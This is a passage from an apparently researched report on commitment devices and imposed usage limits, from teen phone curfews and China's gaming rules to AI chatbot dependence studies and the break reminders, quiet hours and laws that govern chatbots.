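| Identified | She wants to be awake at school | She tries to stop, but sometimes forgets or gives in |
| Integrated | Early nights fit the rest of her life, because she swims before school | She keeps the rule and explains it to her friends |

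People can skip steps or return to earlier ones. The theory also includes intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is enjoyable, but few people enjoy keeping themselves from scrolling. For most limits, the best realistic result is that people consider them worthwhile.

The swimmer may believe in her early nights without having a habit of stopping at nine. Habits and internalised rules fail in different circumstances. If she spends a week at her cousins' house, a habit tied to her own bedroom loses its cue, but she can still apply a rule she believes in. When she is tired and upset, she may stop out of habit even if her belief in the rule isn't enough. Researchers can't distinguish the two by counting minutes of use alone, so they also have to ask people why they stopped and how much thought it took.

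Supporting someone's autonomy usually means explaining the reason for a rule, acknowledging what the person dislikes about it and offering some choice in how to follow it. In 2021, Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues, including Deci and Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, pooled 73 experiments on health programmes based on the theory. They found small to medium improvements in health behaviour at the end of the programmes and at later follow-ups. That is more encouraging than most of the follow-up evidence on self-control tools. However, the programmes dealt with health, not screen time. They also usually combined several techniques, so the result doesn't show how much a choice or an explanation achieves by itself.

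### Reactance

In 1966, the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, which describes how people respond when they feel that someone is taking a freedom away from them. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more, get angry with whoever made the rule or look for a close substitute. The reaction should be stronger when the freedom matters to them, when the threat is large and when they took the freedom for granted. A limit that comes with a child's first phone should therefore meet less resistance than the same limit imposed three years later.

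A person can feel reactance and still obey. The girl might stop at nine every night for a month while planning what to do when the block ends. Her parents would see perfect compliance, but she would be no closer to adopting the rule.

People can also feel reactance to limits they chose themselves, as the frustration of GoalKeeper's users suggests. By the time a limit takes effect, they may no longer want what they wanted when they set it.

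### Why people bind themselves

Economists explain this change of mind by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In a simple version of the model, a person values a plan as:

value = what happens now + β × (everything that happens later)

The number β lies between 0 and 1, and a lower β means a stronger bias. Suppose an hour of scrolling on Tuesday night brings 6 points of enjoyment and causes 10 points of tiredness on Wednesday, and β is 0.5. On Monday, both are in the future, so the hour is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, and the person plans an early night. By Tuesday night, the enjoyment is immediate, so the hour is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1, and the person scrolls.

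Someone who knows on Monday that they will feel differently on Tuesday has a good reason to set a block for Tuesday. Someone who wrongly expects to feel the same way sees no need for one. The model can explain why some people choose commitment devices and why many others who would benefit don't.

For two decades, the most famous evidence on chosen and imposed limits came from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). It reported that people willingly set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, that these deadlines helped, and that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else helped more. In the main experiment, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three texts. Students with weekly deadlines supposedly made an average of 136 corrections, compared with 71 for those with only a final deadline.

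The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) had reported strong signs that someone had tampered with or invented the data. In the group with only a final deadline, 18 of the 20 students exactly matched another student's number of corrections in each of the three texts. The difference between the groups was also larger, relative to the spread in the data, than the difference in height between men and women. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, accepts that much or all of it is false. Ariely has said the data cannot be trusted and that he doesn't know how this happened.

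A new version of the experiment, reported in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2026), had already failed to find the effect. The 120 participants, at an American university, received similar texts but earned more for each error they found and lost more for each day they were late. The deadlines had a negligible effect on errors found, lateness and earnings. According to a 2024 draft of the paper, 51 of the 120 never handed in even the first text, whereas everyone in the original data had handed in all three.

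People still wanted deadlines. Of the 40 participants who could choose their own, 37 set deadlines for the first two texts, even though each day late cost $2 and they could have aimed privately for an early date. Wertenbroch points to other studies in which people wanted to bind themselves, including one of online game players. So the retraction undermines the claim that people's own deadlines help them, but not the claim that many people will bind themselves.

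The draft describes how a deadline backfired in an earlier experiment by Hyndman and Bisin. People could not hand in work late, and they tended to wait until the deadline was close and then run out of time because they had misjudged how hard the task was. The popularity of a commitment device is therefore poor evidence that it works.

### A pledge after paid gym visits

An experiment at the headquarters of a large American company provides much better evidence that a commitment can help a change last. In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) followed 1,000 employees who had access to a gym at work. The researchers randomly chose some to receive $10 a visit, for up to three visits a week, over four weeks. These employees also got free membership for the month, and new members received $20 for joining.

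When the payments ended, the researchers offered a commitment contract to a randomly chosen half of the paid group. Employees who accepted put up some of their own money and pledged to keep using the gym for two more months. They got the money back if they kept the pledge, and it went to charity if they didn't.

Gym visits doubled while the payments lasted, and at least 70% of the increase was new exercise rather than workouts moved from another gym. Employees who had only been paid kept a quarter of the increase in the first month afterwards and lost most of that by the second. Those who were also offered the contract kept half of the increase over those two months and visited the gym 50% more often than the control group. The difference was still detectable a year after the payments ended, and the version published in 2015 reports that it lasted several years.

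Only 12% of the employees who received the offer accepted it. Among those who had been to the gym at least once during the paid month, 22% did. The results cover everyone who received the offer, so they don't compare keen volunteers with everyone else. But the effect is surprisingly large for such a low take-up. By a rough calculation, if only those who signed a contract changed their behaviour, they must each have added, on average, about four times the control group's average number of visits. That is possible because the control group's average is low, as it includes many people who never go. The offer may also have encouraged some people who turned it down.

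This is the strongest case for using a restriction to build a habit. The payments got people started, and the contract kept some of them going for another two months, about as long as Lally and colleagues' median volunteer needed to form a habit. The extra visits continued after the contract ended. People had also tried the gym for a month before deciding whether to pledge, and they chose how much to risk. According to self-determination theory, both should make the pledge easier to accept as their own.

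The gym's log-in records can't show whether the visits became automatic, though. People may have kept going because they were fitter, had made friends there or had already paid for membership. Employees who already exercised regularly were about as likely to make a pledge as the others, so some of the people who made pledges didn't seem to need help.

A pledge to go to the gym gives people a specific action to practise, whereas a pledge to spend less time on a phone would not. The closest equivalent for screen use might be staking money on a pledge to charge the phone in the kitchen five nights a week for two months. None of the phone studies described so far tested a pledge like this.

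### Limits that researchers ask people to follow

A researcher who asks someone to spend only 30 minutes a day on social media imposes a limit but usually can't enforce it. The first three of the Carleton University experiments, in which most people broke their limits, included 644 iPhone users under 30. The researchers wanted to know whether a well-known 2018 result still held. In that study, American students who limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes each a day became less lonely, and those who started out more depressed had fewer symptoms.

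The Carleton participants answered weekly questions about depression, anxiety, loneliness, autonomy, emotions and life satisfaction. The researchers also tried variations, such as limiting only the apps that participants thought affected their mental health most, or asking them to interact online only with people they knew offline. None of these approaches meaningfully improved well-being compared with normal use. The fourth experiment had 229 participants and used a looser limit with daily reminders, and it also found no difference in well-being. The Association for Psychological Science doesn't report the autonomy scores separately, so it is unclear whether the limits made people feel more or less in control.

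Fewer than 5% of the people with a limit in the first three experiments kept to it for at least two of the three weeks. The results therefore provide little evidence about what would happen to people who did cut down to half an hour.

People with a stronger reason to change may respond better. Dolan (2024), in *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues*, describes a study in which a limit of one hour a day for three weeks reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, as well as fear of missing out, in young adults in emotional distress. These participants may have had more to gain or cared more about the goal. Andrea Howard, the senior researcher at Carleton, thinks that people who are unhappy with their social media use or motivated to change it could benefit from a personal plan and continued support.

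### Limits that parents enforce

Parents can enforce a limit with a passcode that their child doesn't know. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) reports a study of 309 households with a child aged 13 to 17. The research company Savanta interviewed parents and children before and after a month in which 78 households changed nothing and the rest tried one of three restrictions. The restrictions covered six platforms, including TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, but not WhatsApp or YouTube.

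| Restriction | Followed fully | Mostly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day for each app | 32 (43%) | 28 (37%) | 15 (20%) |
| No access from 9pm to 7am | 53 (65%) | 23 (28%) | 5 (6%) |
| Apps removed | 51 (70%) | 19 (26%) | 3 (4%) |

The study is qualitative and can't show what effects the restrictions had. Families joined the group they felt most comfortable with, and some later switched to an easier restriction. Savanta relied on what people reported and did not monitor their phones. Families received a £20 bonus for completing their restriction.

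Even so, the table is evidence against the idea that stricter limits always provoke more defiance. More families stuck to removing the apps entirely than to allowing 15 minutes of each a day. This may be partly because families who expected removal to fail had avoided it. The interviews also suggest that the daily limit caused more arguments because it kept cutting teenagers off in the middle of conversations. They asked for more time so often that some parents gave in, whereas families who had removed the apps had less to negotiate each day.

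Removing the apps did the most social harm. Many teenagers had their friends' contacts only in Snapchat, and some missed plans or felt left out. Others turned to laptops and old phones, and some parents then confiscated those too. Reactance could explain some of this, but so could wanting to talk to friends. Several teenagers said they felt calmer after the first week.

Teenagers seemed to learn the most about managing time from the daily limit, despite the arguments over it. They described saving their minutes for messages and noticing how quickly 15 minutes went by. With the night curfew, they often used their phones more before nine or early the next morning, but they reported the most consistent improvements in sleep.

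Many parents found it easier to enforce a restriction when they could say it came from the study. One said their son complied because he knew it was temporary and "not our real life". In self-determination theory, this is external motivation, which gives him no reason to continue after the month ends. The restriction may still have been useful, because a teenager who wouldn't have tried a curfew at a parent's request could find out what it was like to wake up rested, and then have their own reason to keep it. DSIT suggests that the restrictions sometimes helped teenagers develop self-control in this way.

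Many families with the curfew kept some version of it. One 17-year-old planned to go on stopping "between 9 and 10", which sounds more like a personal rule than obedience. Most families wanted to drop or soften the other two restrictions, and some teenagers expected to return to their old habits. The second interviews took place in the month after the restrictions ended, too soon to tell whether these plans and expectations would hold. Some parents said the curfew became routine after a week or two, but their children's apps were still locked at nine then, so nobody could tell whether the routine would last without the lock.

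Teenagers were more positive about a restriction when they understood the reason for it or had some say in it. This fits self-determination theory, although teenagers who get on well with their parents may be both more likely to have a say and more willing to comply. Parents usually set the terms, and their children could only ask for exceptions. Many participants thought a rule suitable for a 13-year-old would be far too harsh at 17, and some teenagers resented losing something they had grown up with.

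### China's limits on gaming

China has imposed limits on a far larger scale. From November 2019, game companies had to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and lock them out between 10pm and 8am. In September 2021, the government cut this to one hour in the evening, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) studied the first of these rules using records of seven billion hours of play from Unity, whose software many developers use to make games. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. On average, 0.77% of accounts had heavy play in the 11 weeks before the rule and 0.88% in the 11 weeks after. The odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14, well below the doubling the researchers had decided in advance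 to treat as important. Several countries without such a rule, including Belgium and Sweden, had larger increases over the same weeks, so the rule probably didn't cause the increase.

Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy didn't work. Children could play on an adult's account, and thousands of small companies may not have checked ages properly. But the records don't contain players' ages, and most players were probably adults. Tencent, China's biggest games company, reported that under-18s accounted for only 6.4% of playing time in its games in September 2020, after the first rule took effect.

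If children made up a similar share of the heavy players in Unity's records, even a perfect rule would have cut heavy play only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. The ordinary rise in heavy play among adults would have hidden a fall that small. Children may have made up a larger share before the rule, but the study still had little chance of detecting an effect if the rule worked. Unity's records also come mainly from smaller companies, while large ones such as Tencent said they were complying. Some children may have moved from Tencent's games to less strict ones, as LocknType's users moved to unlocked apps.

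The study is therefore good evidence that the rule did not sharply reduce heavy gaming across this part of the market. It doesn't show how much the children themselves played, or whether any of them came to agree with the rule.

### When an imposed limit is justified

A limit can be worth having even if it doesn't change what people believe. If a curfew gives a 13-year-old an extra hour of sleep on school nights, that is a benefit even if she hates the curfew and drops it at 18. The case for imposing it then depends on how much harm it prevents, how well it works while it is in force and what the person loses.

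In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may not restrict adults merely for their own good. He made an exception for children, who still need others to protect them from their own actions. Parents already make many decisions that a child can't yet make well, and they can see how a rule affects their child. The case for parental limits weakens as the child grows up. A limit set at 13 should therefore loosen by 17, because older teenagers have a stronger claim to decide for themselves and need some control over their time to learn to manage it.

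Acute harm is the other main case. Mill argued that a bystander may pull back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Once the man knows about the danger, Mill thought, he should normally be free to take the risk. The same reasoning could justify briefly interrupting an adult who is in no state to judge what they are doing, for example after several nights without sleep, and offering help. It would not justify a permanent daily cap on someone who understands the risk and wants to carry on.

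Even a well-meant limit can take away something a person relies on. One 17-year-old in the British study, who had mental health problems, used the phone at night to escape distressing thoughts and found the curfew "completely unfair". A fixed rule applies equally to that teenager and to one watching football clips. Anyone who imposes a limit on people in distress needs to know why they use the phone and offer something in its place.

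Some imposed limits may also be ones that people would choose if everyone else had to follow them. A teenager who quits Snapchat on their own loses touch with friends, but loses much less if the friends quit too. Teenagers in the British study were more willing to accept restrictions that applied to everyone. A single family can't impose such restrictions, but a school or government can. Such a rule resembles a commitment device for a whole group, although it also binds members who don't want it.

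These arguments do little to justify a compulsory limit for an adult who simply spends more time on an app than they would like. That person can judge the costs, and may have reasons for using the app that no one else knows about. Offering them a commitment they are free to refuse respects that judgement. In the gym experiment, only one employee in eight accepted such an offer, but it still raised attendance across the group.

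## What overuse of an AI assistant looks like

Anyone who offers people a limit on an AI assistant has to decide what the limit should apply to. Someone who stays up until three in the morning in a romance with a chatbot character may want to spend less time on it at night. A student who has a chatbot do the week's maths homework in ten minutes spends little time using it, but may fail the exam.

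AI dependence broadly means relying on an AI assistant in a way that is hard to cut back or that weakens the user's own abilities. Definitions vary, and studies that look for people who can't stop using AI find very different users from studies that look for people who feel less capable.

### People who call themselves dependent

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States who used a chatbot at least weekly. They recruited participants in the summer of 2025 through a newsletter for interns and a website for paid research studies. Of the 290, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots.

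The researchers asked about time in four ways. In the table, a correlation of 0 means an answer had no relation to how dependent people felt, and 1 means a perfect match.

| Measure | Correlation with feeling dependent | Typical answer, dependent group | Typical answer, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they used chatbots | 0.53 | Several times a day | Several times a week |
| How their use had changed | 0.35 | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
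| Time since they first used one | 0.21 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent group |
| Length of a session | 0.17 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent group |

Only frequency and growth of use clearly separated the groups. The researchers counted only fairly large differences, so longer sessions may still be weakly linked to dependence. Only five of the 74 people used chatbots for companionship, so the result is poor evidence against state laws that require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours.

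Part of the link with frequency may come from how participants understood the word "dependent". When they explained what dependence looked like, they described people who use chatbots constantly. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day might call themselves dependent for that reason alone, even if it does them no harm. The questionnaire also gave an example of harmless dependence, in which people depend on glasses to see.

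That may help explain why the people who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with statements from existing scales of AI dependence, a result that surprised the researchers. In both groups, the typical response to "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots" and to a statement about trying and failing to cut down was the strongest disagreement available. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales, which draw heavily on addiction research, miss what young adults experience. But some of the 74 may have had a mild reliance that didn't bother them, and others may never have tried to cut down, which would also make them unlikely to look for a limit.

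### Handing over the thinking

Participants described three habits that together made someone dependent. Milton and colleagues call them chronic use, efficiency and delegation.

Chronic use means turning to a chatbot first for almost anything. One participant couldn't start a project without brainstorming with AI, and another knew someone who paused in every conversation to look something up with a chatbot.

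Using a chatbot to save time can change a person's role in their own work. One programmer who used to write all their own code started having a chatbot write large parts of it. They felt pressure to move faster and thought that spending hours alone on a problem was no longer worthwhile.

People who delegate to an AI hand over the thinking as well as the chore. One participant relied entirely on AI to pass a maths class. Another felt they had to consult a chatbot before making any decision, or to calm down when anxious. A third knew a parent who had asked a chatbot what their children's daily routine should be, including bedtimes.

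Better grades gave some students an immediate reason to continue. One knew that the answers wouldn't help later, but used the chatbot "to just get it over with". This resembles the present bias that makes people scroll late at night, except that the student gives up future knowledge instead of sleep.

Many participants felt their abilities were fading. The programmer noticed it in coding, and others in critical thinking or in handling their emotions. Some felt like impostors and wondered whether they had ever had the skills their work seemed to show. Milton and colleagues think this can become a cycle, since people who feel less capable have another reason to ask the chatbot.

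The questionnaire didn't test anyone's skills, however, and a loss of confidence can feel much like a loss of ability. One participant knew they could still learn without a chatbot but found new problems far more intimidating. That person might need only a few successful attempts alone, while someone whose skills have faded would need sustained practice. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test performance, as they do in experiments on keeping users involved in the work.

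### People who tried to stop

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments whose writers said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be.

The largest group, with 125 entries, came from people absorbed in role-play. They built fictional worlds with chatbots and often came to prefer those worlds to their own lives. Another 86 came from people with a strong emotional attachment to a chatbot, which they treated as a close friend or partner. Only 13 described compulsive questioning, in which each answer led to another question until the questioning interfered with the person's work or health. The rest didn't fit clearly into any type.

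Shen and colleagues think all three types share an attraction they call the "AI Genie", which is that people can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. Unlike a novel or a visit from a friend, a chatbot's story can always continue. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 109 described use that dominated the person's thoughts, 63 described conflict with work, study or other parts of life, and 45 described failed attempts to cut down. Two people dreamt that they had relapsed.

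Addiction researchers often look for tolerance, the need for more of something to get the same effect. Here, people seldom described needing longer sessions. More often, they had begun having more conversations and using chatbots for more kinds of task. Milton and colleagues' participants showed a similar pattern, although the two groups used chatbots for very different purposes.

In 79 entries, people said whether something they had tried had helped. The table shows the most common approaches.

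| What people tried | Helpful | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting down or quitting, often by deleting the app or account | 13 | 15 |
| Similar activities or hobbies, for role-play | 18 | 1 |
| More contact with other people, for attachment to a chatbot | 4 | 0 |
| More contact with other people, for role-play | 0 | 3 |

One user had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but had not managed to stop. Deleting an app doesn't relieve the boredom or loneliness that led to the conversations, and anyone can reinstall it within minutes. The substitutes that helped role-players were often similar activities, such as writing stories, drawing or role-playing with other people. One user suggested that someone whose characters were chefs should try cooking. This agrees with habit research, in which a replacement seems to work best when it meets the same need.

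These numbers are very small, though, and they come only from people who chose to post. Someone who deleted the app and never missed it has little reason to write about it, so forums may make deletion look less effective than it is. People who offer advice may also mention the hobbies that worked and leave out the ones that didn't. Shen and colleagues call these results exploratory.

Teenagers described a similar cycle of quitting and returning. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts by users who said they were 13 to 17, from a forum about Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Fifteen posts described a relapse. Some teenagers had deleted the app many times, usually when they could see the harm it was doing, and reinstalled it when they felt low. A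 limit that a teenager sets on a good day therefore has to hold when they feel low and most want comfort.

Teenagers who cut back often did so because something else in their lives had changed. In 18 posts, they described using Character.AI less after making friends, starting a relationship or getting busier. Many hadn't decided to stop. In another 17 posts, they had lost interest because stricter content filters made the conversations dull.

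The filters show that a company can drive people away by making its product worse. But in 22 posts, teenagers were upset about changes to the service, and some grieved for deleted characters as if they had lost a friend. Six posts mentioned trying similar services.

Namvarpour and colleagues found the 318 posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", so the 15 that describe a relapse don't show that 5% of teenage users relapse. Each post also describes only one moment, and its writer may have quit for good a week later.

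### How common the problem is

The choice of forum greatly affects how common dependence appears. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Difficulty with self-regulation was the most common subject, at about 39% of the posts they categorised, including 13% about relapse, recovery and support. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) covers 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. There, 71% of posts mentioned no harm and 9.5% reported emotional dependency or addiction. People who join a forum about addiction have usually decided that they have a problem, while fans of AI companions may play down any problems they have.

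Company records don't have this problem because they include people who never post. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Another figure in the report implies about 700 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be roughly a million people.

OpenAI's figure measures only emotional attachment, so it wouldn't include a student who delegates every essay to ChatGPT but feels no affection for it. It also leaves out services such as Character.AI, where attachment is probably more common. Such figures are hard to check because outside researchers have little access to real conversations.

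Some people use chatbots in ways that could lead to attachment. According to survey figures in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), 4% of American adults use them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% use them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Most of these people may be fine. The paper uses the term "emotional overreliance" only for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy.

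There doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for people who delegate too much. Milton and colleagues' figure of 74 out of 290 is about a quarter, but their sample wasn't representative, and their participants had different ideas of what dependence meant.

### Heavier use and loneliness

Even when heavy use and distress occur together, it is hard to tell which came first. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on this question, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks.

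The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal ones or conversations about whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these. This gives little reason to think that making a chatbot's voice flatter or keeping it off personal subjects would by itself protect users, although four weeks may be too short for an effect to appear.

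The link with heavy use comes from a different comparison, between people who chose how much to use the chatbot. Those who used it more ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use. The researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start, but not for everything that happened afterwards. For example, someone whose flatmate moves out in the second week may become lonelier and therefore talk to the chatbot more. The International AI Safety Report also cites studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities lead people to use AI more heavily.

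On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the experiment than at the start. But they all used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether they would have become less lonely without one. The experiment therefore can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or whether a daily cap would help. To test a cap, researchers would have to give one to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's loneliness with everyone else's.

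### The dispute over "addiction"

Some psychologists object to calling any of this addiction. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux question whether "ChatGPT addiction" exists. As Shen and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is too little evidence that chatbot users suffer serious consequences or become unable to function normally. Without that evidence, calling it addiction risks treating ordinary behaviour as an illness.

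The objection is strong because the usual signs of addiction also appear in harmless enthusiasms. Both Reddit studies of addiction-like use drew on a widely used list of six signs: preoccupation, improved mood, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Few people would say that a keen runner needs treatment, even if she thinks about running at work, feels better after a run, gradually runs further, becomes irritable when injured and argues with her partner about running on Sunday mornings.

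*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) mentions a study whose follow-up, four weeks after it ended, found that word games had been more habit-forming than an AI companion.

Serious harm and a loss of control would distinguish an addict from the runner. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder when people can't control their gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite the harm, typically for a year. Chatbot addiction has no such diagnosis. Shen and colleagues reply that the posts they studied do describe harm, including neglected schoolwork and relationships. In UBC's announcement of the study, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), senior author Dongwook Yoon complains that some researchers deny that the problem is real.

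The posts are good evidence that some people suffer and struggle to stop using chatbots, but weaker evidence of addiction, because a Reddit post can't establish how long the trouble lasted or what caused it. A depressed teenager who talks to a chatbot all night and skips school might have skipped it anyway. Namvarpour and colleagues prefer the term "overreliance", even though the teenagers often wrote about being addicted.

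Calling overuse "addiction" suggests that limits should aim to help the user quit. Quitting may be right for someone who loses every night to role-play, but it makes little sense for a programmer whose job may require a chatbot and who wants to remain able to write code without one.

### Why minutes are a poor measure

Most self-control tools for phones and websites were built for feeds and videos, where people often regret the time they spend. People spend much of their time with an assistant on work they value, and a time cap would cut into that work too. In Milton and colleagues' study, the people who called themselves dependent strongly agreed that they used chatbots to make life easier and to improve their abilities.

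The time spent is itself a problem for some users. One teenager on the Character.AI forum reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, more than half the hours in the week. For someone like that, almost any other use of the time would be an improvement, and a cap or a night-time lock addresses the problem directly. It would not relieve the low moods or loneliness that bring many such users back.

Frequency of use separated Milton and colleagues' groups better than session length did, but it may be only a sign of dependence. If a company limited how often people could open an assistant, they could still delegate just as much by saving up their questions and asking them all at once, much as LocknType's users seem to have bundled their visits to apps.

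Delegating work to an AI assistant can do harm within a single answer, and a break after an hour would come too late to prevent that. The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In another study the report cites, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards those the chatbot suggested.

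A limit on delegation would have to depend on what the person asks for and what they want to be able to do themselves. The second is hard to infer from a conversation. Two people may ask for the same cover letter, one because they never want to write another and the other because they are avoiding practice they need. The report warns that making people do tasks without AI could deprive them of its benefits, and that they often delegate because it is convenient. Refusing to write the letter would inconvenience the first person without helping them.

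## Break reminders, time caps and bans in AI products and law

Most limits on AI assistants count minutes or messages, or exclude users below a certain age. They range in severity from a pop-up that the user can dismiss with one tap to the loss of the whole service.

### Break reminders

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI introduced a break reminder that appears during long ChatGPT sessions. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how long a session has to be, and it planned to keep adjusting when and how the reminder appears. The box has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither label mentions stopping. MyTime's warning box did have a button that closed the app, though people rarely used it.

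OpenAI has since changed the reminder for teenagers. In July, its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent reminders for those who spend long periods in ChatGPT. A month later the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. According to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), the reminder now appears once a teenager has been active for 90 minutes within three hours. A teenager who chats for 50 minutes, spends an hour at dinner and then chats for another 40 would see it.

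None of these announcements reports how many people stop after a reminder. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises to "measure and publish what we are learning", but reports benefits only from study tools. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, call for evidence that the new features work. They wrote the article for Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families.

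Other companies use different thresholds. Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would notify users after an hour-long session. Anthropic lets users of its chatbot, Claude, choose an amount of daily time, after which they see a reminder they can snooze or dismiss (*Set break reminders and quiet hours*). A limit set above their usual use could backfire by becoming an allowance, as TikTok's limits seem to have done. ChatGPT's reminder gives people no such allowance, but it also doesn't let them choose a lower limit.

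### Reminders required by law

Some laws now require reminders, though not always to take a break. A break reminder is meant for someone who has lost track of time, whereas a notice that the chatbot is software is meant for someone who might take it for a person. Such a notice tells people nothing new if they already know they are talking to a machine, and they may still talk to it late into the night. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on users of Replika, a companion app, who relied on it for emotional support while knowing it was artificial.

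The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbots to give break reminders, but only to users the company knows are minors. It defines companion chatbots as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, the company must remind these minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.

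The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT does much more than that, so the law could well cover it. People injured because a company broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An early version of the bill included two requirements that are not in the final law. As summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required notices about the chatbot's nature every three hours for all users. It would also have made companies take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging greater use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals.

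New York's law applies to users of all ages but requires only notices telling them that they are not communicating with a human. China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services cover services that simulate a human personality to provide sustained emotional interaction. Yuan and colleagues report that the measures forbid companies from inducing emotional dependence or offering minors virtual partners or relatives. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) list time quotas and "reality" checks among the Chinese measures but consider their exact scope unclear.

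| Place | In force since | Reminder to take a break | Reminder that the chatbot is not human |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | At least every three hours, for known minors | At least every three hours for known minors; for others, only if they could be misled |
| New York | November 2025 | None | At the start and at least every three hours, for all users |
| China | 15 July 2026 | A December 2025 draft proposed one after two hours of continuous use | "Reality" checks, scope unclear |

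A notice every three hours will reach few people. Minh Luong, who built the companion platform OpenCharacter, says in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) that the average user spent about 30 minutes a day there and the top 1% spent three to four hours. On a platform like that, only about 1% of users would chat long enough to see the notice on a typical day, and even they might miss it if they split the time into several conversations.

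The reports required by California's law also won't show whether the reminders work. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on crisis referrals and on how they handle users' suicidal thoughts, but not on whether anyone takes a break.

### Quiet hours and message quotas

Claude and ChatGPT both have a setting called quiet hours. In Claude it is a soft limit, so someone who opens Claude during these hours sees a reminder that they set the time aside, but can press "Continue". In ChatGPT it is a hard limit that parents can set after linking their account to a teenager's, and the teenager can't use ChatGPT at all during those hours.

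OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that quiet hours are off until a parent sets them and that the teenager can't change them. However, the teenager can end the parent's control at any time by unlinking the accounts, and ChatGPT then notifies the parent. Quiet hours therefore block use only as long as the teenager would rather accept them than explain the unlinking to a parent.

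Some teenagers won't need to unlink their accounts to avoid parental controls. Torney and Radesky ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, and how many families have linked their accounts. They say experience, particularly with social media, shows that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

The controls also end abruptly. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, account holders get about a week's notice before their teen protections end, including any quiet hours a parent has set. Someone whose ChatGPT has locked at ten every night for years may have had little practice at stopping without the lock.

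Message quotas are also hard limits, although companies set them to control costs. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that free accounts have a usage threshold, and that a user who reaches it may get no more answers for several hours. Anthropic tells users that its quiet hours and break reminders are separate from their plan's usage limits.

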